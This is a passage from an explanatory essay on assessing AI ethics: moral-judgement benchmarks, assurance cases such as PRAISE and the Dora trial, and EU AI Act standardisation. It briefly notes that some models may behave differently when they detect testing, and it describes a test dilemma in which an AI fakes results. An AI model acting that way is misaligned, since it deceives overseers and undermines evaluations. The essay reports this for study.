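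These models are two or three years old, and newer ones may be much more consistent. But the *Nature* paper still lists sensitivity to wording as a main obstacle to testing, and cites models that gave opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended form. Testers can easily check for the problem by shuffling the options and rerunning the test.

### What a model says and what it does

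People who know what is right do not always do it, and a written test measures only what they know. Lazar distinguishes analytical competence, which is recognising and understanding reasons, from practical competence, which is being disposed to act on them. He admits that his group has mostly studied analytical competence, and that people do not usually become better behaved by earning a doctorate in moral philosophy.

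A model's answers can differ even between two written tests. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to pick the more important value in every pair from a list of 16. They also gave the models 3,000 dilemmas in which such values conflict. In one, an AI system discovers that another AI has been faking some of its results, but exposing it would halt drug trials that are helping dying patients. Each choice counted as a win for the values behind it, and the researchers ranked the values by their wins. Both models put privacy 14th when asked directly, but first in their choices on the dilemmas.

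A rank correlation is 1 if two lists are in the same order and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The correlation between the stated and chosen rankings was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude, so what the models professed was of little use for predicting what they chose. These figures do not show that the models choose the opposite of what they profess, because with only 16 values, a correlation between about −0.5 and 0.5 could easily be due to chance.

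Chiu and colleagues call these choices revealed preferences, the economists' term for what people actually buy or do. But the models were answering questions about imaginary situations, and evidence about conduct has to come from systems that can act. Snoswell and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, warn that how well a language model understands moral concepts does not predict how well its behaviour conforms to them.

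A model could get full marks on a written test of moral judgement and still not act on that judgement. It might also behave well but explain its behaviour badly. A developer who wants to know how an agent will treat people has to observe it working in a setting as close as possible to the real one. Even then, some models may behave differently if they detect that they are being tested.

### What a high score entitles someone to claim

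Suppose a developer announces that its model scored 92% on a benchmark of 1,000 moral scenarios. If the test was sound, the developer can say that this version of the model gave the same answer as most of the labellers in 920 written cases. It should also say which countries the labellers came from and how it recruited them. If the cases were drawn independently and at random from a larger collection, it can add that the model would probably score between 90% and 94% on the whole collection. If it also shuffled and reworded the options, it can report how often the model's answers stayed the same.

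A developer claiming that the model has good moral judgement would have to defend the labellers' answers and show that the model reached its own answers for relevant reasons and would do as well on unfamiliar cases. A claim that the model behaves well would need evidence of how it acts. A hospital that wanted help ranking patients for organ transplants would need more specific evidence. It would have to test the model on realistic patient records, with the model connected to the software it would actually use, and score the results against the priorities that its transplant authority has adopted. Someone would still have to be accountable for those priorities, whatever the tests showed.

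Failing a test of moral judgement can justify a firmer conclusion than passing one. Suppose a model ranks patients for liver transplants, and one patient clearly needs a liver more urgently than another. If the model reverses their order when a clerk relabels them from 1 and 2 to A and B, the hospital can reject it without settling any dispute in moral philosophy, because no plausible view of ethics makes a patient's priority depend on a label.

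## Assurance arguments for ethical acceptability

A hospital or city can test a system's safety, fairness and even moral judgement, and still not know whether to use it. The results arrive in separate reports, and a change that improves one result may make another worse. Engineers use assurance cases to combine many kinds of evidence in support of one claim. Porter and colleagues, at the University of York, propose using an assurance case for the whole ethical question, with "ethically acceptable" as the top-level claim instead of the "acceptably safe" of a safety case. Their template is called PRAISE (principles-based ethics assurance).

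The proposal is partly an answer to critics of ethical principles for AI. Companies and public bodies published more than 80 sets of such principles between 2014 and 2019. One critic, Munn, calls them meaningless because they leave contested terms undefined, isolated because engineers ignore them, and toothless because nobody enforces them. An assurance case can help with the first complaint, since its authors have to define their terms and say what supports each claim. Whether engineers take notice will probably depend on whether regulators ask for such cases.

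### No reasonable objection

In PRAISE, using a system is ethically acceptable if the people it affects "could not reasonably reject" its use in the intended setting. The definition does not require everyone to agree, since somebody will object to almost anything. If a cyclist objects to driverless taxis because they put her in danger and do nothing for her, the city clearly has to answer her complaint. It may not have to answer a neighbour who objects because he finds them ugly.

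The definition comes from social contract theories, on which a rule is justified if free and equal people would agree to it. John Rawls imagined them choosing behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. T. M. Scanlon asked what nobody could reasonably reject if everyone was looking for terms that others could accept too. PRAISE follows Scanlon because Porter and colleagues doubt that people in a meeting can forget who they are, and think it more realistic to hold them to a shared aim.

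The top claim is about using the system, which also involves its design. A firm can misuse a perfectly engineered taxi, and driving a car carefully does not make its use ethically acceptable if its makers exploited their workers.

### How the principles become claims

Porter and colleagues take four principles from medical ethics and turn each into a claim. A fifth, transparency, supports the others.

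| Principle | Claim | Example for the taxi service |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | The service benefits identified groups | Passengers travel more easily |
| Non-maleficence | It causes no unjustified harm | Its cameras do not invade pedestrians' privacy |
| Respect for autonomy | It does not unduly limit people's control over their lives | Passengers can stop a car that malfunctions |
| Justice | Benefits, remaining risks and limits on autonomy are fairly distributed | Nobody bears risk for other people's convenience alone |
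| Transparency | People have the information they need to judge the other claims | Investigators can find out why engineers chose the training data |

Justice comes directly under the top claim, with benefit, harm and autonomy beneath it. Someone filling in the template would start with the benefits. In the taxi example, six groups might gain or lose: passengers, other people in the area, workers, the manufacturer, the operator and the city council. For each benefit to each group, the firm has to identify what kind it is, how likely it is, how important it is to that group, and how somebody will check that it lasts. The claims about harm have the same four parts, with severity in place of importance.

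If each of the six groups has three benefits and three risks, the case has 36 entries and 144 claims before anyone considers autonomy or justice. A quarter of those claims are about how much a benefit matters or how bad a harm is.

The claims about autonomy cover only people in close contact with the system. The firm has to rule out five ways of taking control away from them:

- The service might nudge people into choices they would not make on reflection.
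- It might deceive or misinform them.
- The software might respond to the wrong facts. A woman alone in a taxi at night may not want it to pick up a drunken stag party, even if that is the efficient route.
- People might have no chance to give or refuse informed consent. Where asking everyone is not feasible, Porter and colleagues would let a trustworthy regulator consent for them.
- People might be unable to stop a malfunctioning car or get out of its way.

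A limit on autonomy counts against the service only if it is "undue", and PRAISE does not define that word.

### From the top claim to an air sensor

One possible benefit of the taxis is cleaner air for people who live along the route. This branch of the argument runs down from the top claim through justice, beneficence, and residents as a group that benefits, to cleaner air as their benefit. The four smaller claims are under cleaner air. The first is easy to support, since cleaner air is plainly an environmental benefit.

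The second, about likelihood, needs measurements. Porter and colleagues do not describe how to make them, so these figures are invented. Suppose sensors on the taxi routes show that nitrogen dioxide fell from 32 to 28 micrograms per cubic metre in the service's first year. On similar streets without taxis, it fell from 32 to 29. Nitrogen dioxide on the taxi routes would probably have fallen by three micrograms without the service, so the firm can claim credit for about one of the four, provided that the two sets of streets were alike in other ways.

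The third claim is that this matters to residents. Doctors might estimate how many asthma attacks a one-microgram reduction prevents, and residents can say how much they care about that. Porter and colleagues say that how to measure such benefits is an open question, and they suggest consulting the people concerned. The last claim is that the benefit will continue, which requires the city to keep the sensors running.

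The result goes into a table of benefits, with one entry for each group. Two similar tables record the remaining risks and the limits on autonomy. The argument about justice is based on all three tables.

### Weighing the groups against one another

The argument about justice has three steps. The first, which Porter and colleagues adapt from Hansson's work on risk, removes unacceptable combinations of roles. No group may bear only risk, anyone who bears risk for very little in return must be compensated, and nobody who bears risk may have their autonomy unduly limited. The taxi service would break the first rule if pedestrians gained nothing from it. The firm could then redesign the cars, the city could change the streets, or somebody could compensate the pedestrians. If none of these measures solves the problem, the taxis should not run.

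The second step is to assess whether the service would entrench existing inequalities. If wheelchair users could not enter the taxis, the gap between their mobility and everyone else's would widen. If the new service displaced the old one, poorer residents might have to go further to find an affordable ride.

In the last step, a team from several disciplines discusses the three tables with the affected groups or their representatives. They use reflective equilibrium, which Burton and colleagues recommend to designers, and adjust their judgements and principles until these fit each other and the practical facts. The discussion ends when nobody has to make an "unpalatable" compromise to accept the result.

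In the taxi example, residents might agree on the condition that the council publishes the air-quality data and reconsiders the service if air quality falls below an agreed level. Other conditions might include street changes for vulnerable pedestrians, privacy guarantees, and retraining for cab drivers. To stop the richest party from dominating, Porter and colleagues want the most vulnerable groups to be well represented and an independent person, such as an ethicist, to keep the discussion focused on its aim.

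### Letting other people choose the goal

PRAISE defines acceptability and supplies the main claims, and the people affected help to fill them in. *Ethical Assurance* (Burr and Leslie, 2021) prescribes less of the structure. It describes a cycle in which a team reflects on its ethical goals, acts on them, and justifies the result with evidence, from the first plans to the system's retirement. People whom the system will affect help choose the goals. Templates should come later, preferably from arguments that several real cases share.

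One example is a hospital tool that estimates which incoming patients are likely to deteriorate. The team developing it wants it to advance health equity. If the team trains the model under a mathematical fairness constraint and shows that the model satisfies it, that does not yet support the claim that the model is fair. The argument also needs what Stephen Toulmin called a warrant, a reason for thinking that the evidence bears on the claim. When someone hears a knock, the fact that she was expecting a friend at that time is a warrant for concluding that he is probably at the door. In the hospital, the warrant might be that a representative group of patients and experts discussed the possible constraints and chose this one.

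An assurance argument is a good place to record a value judgement, because readers can see exactly where the measurements stop. A representative group has a better claim than the developer to choose the constraint, but it could still choose badly, so its choice does not prove that the constraint is fair.

Menon and Alexander, in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, show how to turn an already stated ethical position into a design. They recount an example in which a driverless car has a small car on its left and a truck on its right. Keeping closer to the small car protects the driverless car's own passengers, who would fare worse in a collision with the truck, while keeping closer to the truck protects other people, because the truck shields its occupants better than the small car does.

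A developer first has to state which of these risks it will accept to reduce the other. Engineers then turn that decision into a requirement, such as leaving at least 20 centimetres more room beside the lighter vehicle, and test whether the car meets it. Menon and Alexander also require evidence that the developers followed a professional code and that someone will watch for new behaviour after release. They require the ethical position to comply with human rights law and fit the norms of the place where the car will drive, but do not otherwise specify what it should be.

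A firm that puts passengers first and one that puts other road users first could therefore both complete much of the case. Each would have a conditional result, that its car behaves as the firm's stated position requires. *E-LENS* (2025) has a similar top claim, that an AI model meets its defined ethical requirements. This claim is less ambitious than the one in PRAISE and easier to support with tests. It would still be useful to a pedestrian if developers told the public when a car favours its passengers, as Menon and Alexander think they should.

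### Four workshops on Dora

In *Ethics in conversation*, Kaas, Porter and colleagues (2023) describe the first trial of PRAISE on a real system, in which they worked through the pattern in four workshops. The system was Dora, an automated agent that telephones patients, for example after cataract surgery, asks about their symptoms, and refers those with possible complications to a clinician. By 2023, 12 trusts in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) had commissioned it. Three of the six authors were from York and three from Ufonia, the company that makes Dora.

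They began with a good deal of technical evidence. In one study, Dora picked out 94% of the cataract patients whom an ophthalmologist thought needed attention, and correctly cleared 86% of the rest. In a review of 1,015 calls, 742 patients answered and finished the call, and 445 of them (60%) no longer needed an appointment. In a survey of 170 patients with an average age of 76, the median score for willingness to recommend Dora was nine out of ten.

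In the workshops, the group realised that it had considered risks to clinicians less thoroughly than risks to patients, hospitals and the company. Dora might relieve clinicians of dull calls, or it might leave them with only the difficult patients and wear them out faster. Trainees might lose the routine calls on which they learn. Clinicians might also take the blame for harm caused by a system that their hospital chose and that they could barely influence. Giving them more control would mean fewer simultaneous calls, since Dora can call 80 patients at once and nobody can supervise 80 conversations.

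The calls also do not suit patients who speak little English or have cognitive impairments, although these patients may still gain if Dora frees clinicians' time. At one site, the average wait for follow-up had been six weeks, and the target fell to three or four. The group suggested that patients should be able to choose a human caller and have a number to ring with worries. It also suggested that hospitals and Ufonia spend some of their gains on staff and infrastructure, and that hospitals clarify who is responsible when something goes wrong.

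On the central question, the group found that unacceptable combinations of roles "do not clearly arise". But this assumed that the limits on patients' and clinicians' autonomy were not undue, which the group had been unable to decide. Kaas and colleagues point out that NHS clinicians already follow many protocols they did not choose. That makes Dora less unusual, but customary limits can still be unfair. The group also had no common scale for comparing, say, a patient's health with a clinician's professional skills, so it could list the gains and losses in its tables but not add them up.

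The workshops did not yet include patient representatives, frontline clinicians or regulators, although the authors planned to invite them. This gap is serious because the last step depends on the people affected, and because half the authors worked for the company. The authors did at least identify problems that were inconvenient for the company.

Porter and colleagues gave three criteria for success: people can use the pattern, it raises issues that other methods would miss, and it leads to practical changes. The trial provides some evidence that people can use the pattern. Kaas and colleagues think it brought out issues that people might otherwise have overlooked, but nobody had examined Dora by another method for comparison. They report suggestions, but no changes that a hospital had made.

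### Putting the ethical argument above the safety case

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) connects PRAISE to the engineering of the system. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The ethical argument is at the top, with safety as one principle among several. Below it is an argument that the whole system is safe where people will use it, and below that are arguments about the AI models inside. A reviewer should be able to trace a claim about harm to patients down to the data used to train a model.

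One of their examples covers the lower part of that route. Doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may give drugs that raise blood pressure, and a sudden change of dose can be dangerous. Researchers compared an AI system's recommendations with what clinicians had done in the same 2,160 cases. The clinicians made large changes in 60 of them, and the AI recommended large changes in 756. Retraining the system with a penalty for large changes reduced its number to 170.

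This evidence shows that the penalty worked, but not that 170 is acceptable. The number is still nearly three times the clinicians', though some of those changes may have been right for the patient. A hospital that follows the trace upwards will find a judgement about risk at the next level, and further up it will have to weigh that risk against the benefits of earlier or more consistent treatment.

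BIG also covers general-purpose models, which PRAISE did not treat separately. The top claim for such a model is that its capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes, and whoever writes the case has to define "unacceptable". Habli and colleagues call for case studies, which are needed because none of their own examples follows a real system from the ethical argument to the model.

Other projects have tried ethical assurance with wider groups. The Alan Turing Institute brought together policy-makers, regulators, developers and researchers to build cases about digital mental healthcare on a prototype platform. *Fair by design* (2024) describes an open-source tool for writing such cases and applies the approach to the fairness of systems that support clinical decisions. The project behind *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Health and Healthcare*, funded by a partnership between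 the University of York and Lloyd's Register Foundation, also held workshops. Such workshops can show whether people can build the arguments. To find out whether the arguments improve decisions, researchers could give one panel an ethics case and another an ordinary briefing on the same system, then compare the problems each panel finds.

### Does the definition assume a moral theory?

The ethical theory behind an assurance argument affects its verdict. In the hypothetical country where driverless cars save 40 lives a year, people who never ride in them bear more risk and get no benefit. Under PRAISE, the cars are unacceptable unless somebody removes that risk or compensates these people. A utilitarian, who judges policies by their total effect on well-being, could accept all the same figures and reach a different verdict. She would also want the compensation if it was affordable, but if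 it was not, she would probably introduce the cars anyway to save the 40 lives.

Porter and colleagues call their principles credible and promising, but do not claim that they are the only route to an ethical system or that following them guarantees one. They also let participants bring in other principles during the final discussion, which makes the template more flexible but does not make the top claim neutral. Someone could reply that the utilitarian may count every objection to saving the most lives as unreasonable. The whole dispute would then be about what "reasonably" means, and the definition would no longer help to resolve it.

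The definition also leaves open whose objections count. Porter and colleagues ask whether to include the miners of the raw materials, the workers who label training images, and future generations. They worry that leaving them out to keep the case manageable could become "wilful myopia". A case that covers only the city might contain no reasonable objection to a taxi, even if its battery minerals came from a mine that poisons people living nearby.

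### Who decides that an objection is unreasonable?

Suppose a 58-year-old cab driver rejects the service because he will lose his livelihood, and he regards the offer of retraining as an insult. If the discussion cannot end until he accepts the terms, he has a veto, and so does the taxi firm. If it can end without his agreement, somebody has judged his objection unreasonable. PRAISE makes the independent ethicist responsible for keeping people focused on a fair conclusion, but it does not specify whether she may overrule anyone or who would appoint her.

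Agreement among the people consulted does not show that a system is ethically acceptable either. Scanlon's test concerns what people *could* reasonably reject, so a lone objector may be right, and a unanimous meeting may have left out everyone with a good complaint. In Amsterdam, the manager of the Smart Check pilot thought the members of the city's Participation Council were too emotional, which shows how easily those in charge can discount an objection.

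An ethics case should therefore state each serious objection in words the objector accepts, name whoever ruled on it, and give the reasons for any rejection. The cab driver's objection may still be rejected, but he can show the ruling to a councillor or a journalist and ask whether the reasons are good.

### What a diagram adds

The Goal Structuring Notation uses the same rectangular box for the claim that a car stops within 20 metres and the claim that a distribution of risk is fair, so a reader could easily suppose that engineers had established both in the same way. The supporting boxes below the claims may reinforce this impression. For example, workshop minutes are good evidence that the participants accepted a distribution, but much weaker evidence that it is fair.

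Engineers can make the same mistake with safety. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes a template for arguing that a system's risk is acceptable because the system complies with an established framework. The paper describes this reasoning as deductive, but it is deductive only if we add the premise that any compliant system has an acceptable level of risk. Someone has to defend that premise, and a diagram can make it easy to overlook.

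Burr and Leslie consider the worry that firms will use ethical assurance to make bad projects look respectable. They reply that making an argument explicit exposes its weak points to criticism. They also count it as an advantage that new evidence or a good objection can overturn the case. Their reply is persuasive if critics can read the argument. But safety cases are usually confidential, and even a published one could contain too many documents for readers to get through. Burr and Leslie recognise the second danger. They want outsiders to be able to question the claims, so they would use a simpler notation than engineers do.

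An open assurance case is much more useful to people who disagree than a statement that the service is ethical, because they can dispute one part without arguing about the whole service at once. A resident can dispute the air-quality figures, the cab driver can dispute the compensation, and the utilitarian can accept everything below the top claim and reject the definition.

This works less well for the final balance. In reflective equilibrium, judgements and principles support each other, but the notation does not allow loops, so the whole discussion has to go into a single box. Someone who thinks the group gave too much weight to convenience and too little to privacy can point to that box, but not to a particular step within it that they reject. A written account of the discussion would help more than another diagram.

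Porter and colleagues insist that PRAISE supports human deliberation, and that nobody should automate it or work through it mechanically. That is a fair answer to the objection that they are trying to calculate ethics, but it does not prevent misuse. Safety engineers also intend safety cases to support deliberation, yet Habli and colleagues acknowledge that a safety case can degenerate into paperwork, as a review found after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. A firm that has to fill in 144 boxes before a launch date will be tempted to treat the template as a form. Burr and Leslie suggest matching the effort to the risk, so that a low-risk project might need only a short record of the team's reflections.

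### Which claims evidence can support

The claims in an ethics case need different kinds of support. For the taxi service, they divide roughly as follows.

| Part of the case | What evidence can support | What somebody has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of "ethically acceptable" | Whether the authors used it consistently | Whether it is the right test |
| Groups affected | Who gains, and who faces a risk | How far along the supply chain and into the future to look |
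| Benefits | Whether they occur and last | How much they matter |
| Harms | How often they occur and what causes them | How bad they are, and which are unjustified |
| Autonomy | Whether passengers understand the service and can stop the car | Which limits are undue |
| Combinations of roles | Whether a group bears risk and gains nothing | What compensation is enough |
| Existing inequalities | Whether the service widens them | Which of them are unjust |
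| Final balance | What the participants accepted, and who was missing | Whether the balance is fair |
| Transparency | Whether readers can find and understand the information | How much information they are owed |

Every row needs a decision, even those with the best evidence, but some decisions are harder than others. Nearly everyone would agree that a broken leg is worse than a late taxi, while people may never agree on how much extra danger to pedestrians a disabled passenger's independence can justify. It would make sense to spend most of the meeting on the harder questions.

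The top claim, that the service is ethically acceptable, depends on all these decisions, so further tests alone cannot establish it. The taxi firm can report that the evidence supports the claim given this definition, this list of affected groups and the council's rulings on compensation and autonomy. The cab driver can then see that the council, not an engineer, decided that retraining was enough.

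## How engineers and ethicists can divide the work

The cab driver can't see that the council ruled on his retraining unless the ethics case separates the council's decisions from the engineers' measurements. To separate them, engineers and ethicists have to understand each other's terms and agree on who decides what. In January 2021 the University of York held a workshop on these problems for 19 engineers, ethicists and policy specialists.

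### Words with two meanings

Ordinary words, including "ethics", "standards" and "autonomous", caused trouble at the workshop. An engineer who asks for the standard on braking usually wants a numbered document that describes test procedures, while an ethicist who asks what standard the brakes should meet may want to know how many injuries people should tolerate, and why. Both could agree that a taxi "meets the standard" without noticing that they mean different things. "Autonomous" describes a car that drives itself, but in medical ethics it describes a patient who makes her own decisions. Making a car more autonomous in the first sense could therefore reduce its passengers' autonomy in the second.

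"Ethics" can refer to several activities. In *What is AI Ethics?*, Alpsancar (2023) distinguishes between setting rules, such as codes of conduct, following them during development, and checking compliance through boards and audits. She argues that all three require constant reflection on the rules themselves. When a manager says her team has "done the ethics", she may mean only that somebody completed an audit, while an ethicist may think she means that somebody asked whether the product should exist.

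A short glossary would prevent many of these misunderstandings. It would help less with "fair", because people who disagree about fairness often already understand each other.

In his guidance for the Alan Turing Institute, David Leslie, Burr's co-author on ethical assurance, separates the values that guide a project from the principles for carrying it out. The values are to respect people's dignity, connect with them, care for their wellbeing and protect the public interest. The principles are fairness, accountability, sustainability and transparency. Suppose a hospital is considering triage software that ranks emergency patients by how urgently they need a doctor. Its staff can use the values to discuss whether software should rank sick people at all. If they decide it should, engineers can apply the principles by building features such as a log of every recommendation. But the engineers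 still have to make value judgements. For example, fairness can be measured in several ways, and Amsterdam's analysts had to choose between them.

The workshop also distinguished assuring an organisation from assuring a system. An auditor of the triage tool's developer might check that it trains its staff, investigates complaints and lets someone stop a release. A tester of the tool would count how many seriously ill patients it sends to the waiting room. The firm could do well in the audit while its tool did badly in the test or, with luck, the reverse. Evidence about the firm is most useful for things nobody can test yet, such as next year's software update.

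There are at least three ways to relate qualitative claims, such as "the tool treats patients with respect", to quantitative ones, such as "the tool misses 4% of seriously ill patients". The first is to turn the qualitative claim into a number, perhaps a score on a patient survey. This makes the claim testable, but the score may mostly measure something else, such as how polite the receptionist was. The second is to use numbers as partial support for the qualitative claim and explain why they bear on it. The third is to report the two separately and let the decision maker weigh them. The second usually seems best for an assurance case, because a critic can then accept the numbers and dispute the explanation.

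### Assessing risk and managing it

Chemical regulators had already tried to divide the work. Around 1980, critics suspected officials at American agencies of adjusting their estimates of cancer risk to suit the rules they wanted. Congress asked for a study, which the US National Research Council published in 1983 as *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*. It distinguished risk assessment, which estimates how much harm a substance may do, from risk management, which decides what to do about it. Assessors would find out whether the substance causes harm, how the harm varies with the dose and how much of it people take in, then combine the answers into an estimate. Managers would weigh that estimate against costs, politics and the available technology.

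The council did not want to move the assessors into a separate agency, although people sometimes remember its proposal as a plan to isolate scientists from politicians. It also recognised that assessors often have to choose between assumptions without enough evidence to settle the matter, as in the dispute over whether dioxins have a safe dose. It recommended that agencies write guidelines for such choices in advance.

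The council revised the model in *Understanding Risk* (1996). An assessment can be scientifically sound and still answer a question that none of the people at risk had asked. The council therefore wanted officials, scientists and affected people to deliberate together from the time they decide what to study. The scientists would then do their analysis, and the group would discuss it and perhaps ask for more. In the Dublin hospital, engineers might plan to measure the average waiting time. A patient whose mother speaks only Polish might ask whether the tool works for people who cannot describe their symptoms in English, and the engineers could add that question to the trial before it started.

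The best argument for separation is accountability. If a tester reports how many patients the tool missed and the medical director decides whether that is acceptable, patients know whom to question about each. If one team does both, it may be tempted to relax its definition of "missed" as the launch date approaches. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how commercial pressure at Boeing suppressed many safety activities for a new subsystem in its 737 MAX-8 aircraft. Boeing argued to regulators that the subsystem's success in a military tanker was enough evidence. But the MAX-8 version differed in important ways that nobody explained to pilots, and fatal accidents followed.

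The main argument against separation is that the analysis contains value judgements that the manager never sees. Kroll and colleagues discuss a model that American health providers used to identify patients who needed extra care. Its developers used the cost of a patient's past treatment as a proxy for how ill the patient was. Black patients in the US spend far less on healthcare than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers were worried about bias but did not notice it in their choice of proxy. A manager who received only a report on how accurately the model predicted costs would have had no reason to question that choice.

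The choice of which risks to assess can be just as hard to see. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, criticises the International AI Safety Report, to which 96 experts contributed, for listing many risks without discussing how complete the list was or how the experts had agreed on it. Dobbe also argues that safety cannot be properly described in technical terms alone, because it is a property of a whole system that includes people and organisations. Kroll and colleagues add that accidents can happen even when every component works as its designers specified. The triage tool might rank patients accurately and still cause deaths if nurses stopped checking on the people it had ranked low. A tester told to assess the software would not discover this.

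These are good reasons to assess more than the software and to involve more people in planning the assessment, but they don't justify having the same person measure a risk and accept it. The hospital could ask patients, nurses and engineers to agree on what to count, then make the analysts responsible for the counting and the medical director responsible for the decision. This keeps most of the accountability that the council wanted in 1983. It takes more time than either a purely technical trial or a public meeting, and a hospital with a small budget may reasonably do it only for tools that could kill someone.

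### Who should make the value judgements

Engineers will always make some of the ethical decisions. Somebody has to decide what a triage tool does when a nurse forgets to enter a patient's blood pressure, and parliaments will not debate details like that. Engineers also know which options are feasible. But they are not trained to judge how much longer a man with a broken wrist should wait so that a woman with chest pains can see a doctor sooner, and their employer may have an interest in the answer.

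SHERPA, a European research project, recommends that committees writing technical standards invite ethicists. Professional AI ethicists now have their own technical standard, EN 18274:2026, which covers competence requirements and appears in a list from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité.

A competent ethicist can notice when the meaning of "fair" changes halfway through an argument. She can point out that a principle used to reject the tool would also rule out the nurses it replaces. She probably also knows the standard objections to each position and can say which have good answers. Other people can check her reasoning, so she is entitled to tell a board that its argument is bad, even if every member likes the conclusion.

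An ethicist's expertise does not entitle her to choose the conclusion for others. Equally competent ethicists disagree about whether to save the most lives or give priority to the worst off, and no experiment will show who is right. We can check a toxicologist's predictions against results in rats, but ethicists have no comparable record. Even an ethicist who was always right would need some further claim to authority. A surgeon usually knows better than her patient whether an operation will help, but she still needs the patient's consent. But where nearly all ethicists agree, as they do that researchers should not experiment on people without consent, a hospital that ignores them owes a very good explanation.

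Affected people have a stronger claim, because they bear the consequences and often know of problems that nobody else has noticed. But their interests conflict, and the ten patients on a panel cannot consent on behalf of everyone who will arrive by ambulance next year. Affected people should help choose what the hospital measures, and the hospital should publish their objections.

Elected bodies can decide for people who disagree because voters can remove them. They do not have time to set a limit for every piece of software, so they delegate to regulators. For the triage tool, parliament could sensibly decide whether software may rank patients and which inequalities the law forbids. A health regulator could set minimum requirements for all hospitals, and each hospital's board could make them stricter. Engineers would make the remaining choices and report any that could change the result.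 This works only if each body makes the decisions assigned to it, and legislators are tempted to pass difficult decisions down.

### Technical standards under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the largest current example of this kind of delegation. It regulates "high-risk" uses of AI, including emergency triage, mostly by stating general aims. According to *Standardised bias?*, Article 10 requires developers to look for possible sources of bias in their data and to prevent or reduce certain kinds of bias, but leaves much of the detail to technical standards.

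The European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, both private organisations, are writing these technical standards at the European Commission's request. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, consists of experts appointed through national standards bodies. The Commission reviews the standards and, if satisfied, cites them in the EU's Official Journal. The law then presumes that a developer who follows a cited standard has met the corresponding requirements. Developers may use another method, but *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) explains that they would have to defend it line by line, so most will probably prefer to follow the standard. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) predicted that standardisation was "arguably where the real rule-making" would occur.

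Some of those rules concern values. *Value-Laden Areas for Standardisation in the AI Act* discusses which harms should count as risks. These could be limited to effects on what people get, such as a loan or a job, or could also include stereotyped descriptions of people. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* notes that the EU had never before used technical standards to attest that a product respects fundamental rights. Its earlier standards dealt with product safety.

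The European Commission's criteria for reviewing technical standards make it difficult for a committee to stay out of these questions. According to the Commission's reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible and show compliance objectively, and it should avoid interpreting the law. For fairness, these criteria conflict. To write a reproducible test of whether a triage tool is fair enough, the experts have to choose a measure and a limit, and in doing so they interpret what the law means by bias. They can avoid this by requiring developers only to choose and document a measure, but then each developer makes the value judgement.

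The committee's discretion has limits. *It's complicated* (2025) notes that the committee has to work within the law, and that the European Parliament or a member state can formally object to a technical standard after the Commission has cited it. Besides engineers, the committee includes representatives of trade unions, consumer groups, small businesses and Equinet, a network of equality bodies.

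Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group whose complaint led to the inquiry, says that large technology companies dominate the committee, but the Commission cites a March 2025 survey in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, not who employs them. A seat also doesn't guarantee influence. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, reported that most of the experts it had consulted saw prohibitive barriers to civil society's participation, including the time required and the complexity of the process.

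The Commission replies that the work requires technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the results. These are good reasons for engineers to write the test methods, but much weaker reasons for them to decide how much inequality between patients a test should allow.

### Where the technical standards stand

The work is late. Its deadline has moved from April 2025 to August 2026, according to a timeline published by the Council of the EU. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that the two organisations adopted in October 2025 to speed up the work. A draft that gets a positive response in public consultation can skip the final vote, and the committee deals with any comments in the next version. A limit may therefore take legal effect before the committee has answered someone who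 objects to it.

EN 18286, on quality management, is the first technical standard to support the Act. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of regulations, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October after the Commission cited it. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the standard sets requirements for how a developer organises, documents and controls its work. In the York workshop's terms, it helps to assure an organisation. A developer could comply with it fully without anyone having decided how many patients a triage tool is allowed to miss.

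ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on AI management, might have saved some of this work, but the European Commission judged it unsuitable, partly because it treats "risk" as uncertainty about an organisation's objectives, while the Act is concerned with harm to people. Under the standard's definition, a company could manage its risk very well by insuring itself against lawsuits over such harm, even if people were still being harmed.

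The documents closer to the hard questions are unfinished. A draft of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for consultation in May, and its cybersecurity document, *prEN 18282*, is listed for publication in January 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the delay as one reason for amending the EU AI Act. Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026) reports that the rules for listed high-risk uses will now apply from 2 December 2027, and others from August 2028.

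The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed her inquiry on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She concluded that the Commission holds the two organisations accountable and reviews the substance of their work, but she encouraged it to press them for more transparency. Whether private committees should have this role at all is a separate question. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research institute, argues that the Act risks relying on them too much.

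Since a court ruling in March 2024, the public has had a right to see technical standards that the Commission has cited, because they form part of EU law. The Commission says this right does not cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. A patient will be able to read any final limit, but not find out who argued for it or who wanted a stricter one.

### Ethical disclosure by default

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Three pathways for standardisation and ethical disclosure by default*, consider what committees should do with such ethical questions. Committees could answer the questions themselves, but they have little democratic authority to do so. They could instead look for an existing consensus and write it down, but that consensus may be weak, and people may then feel safer than they should.

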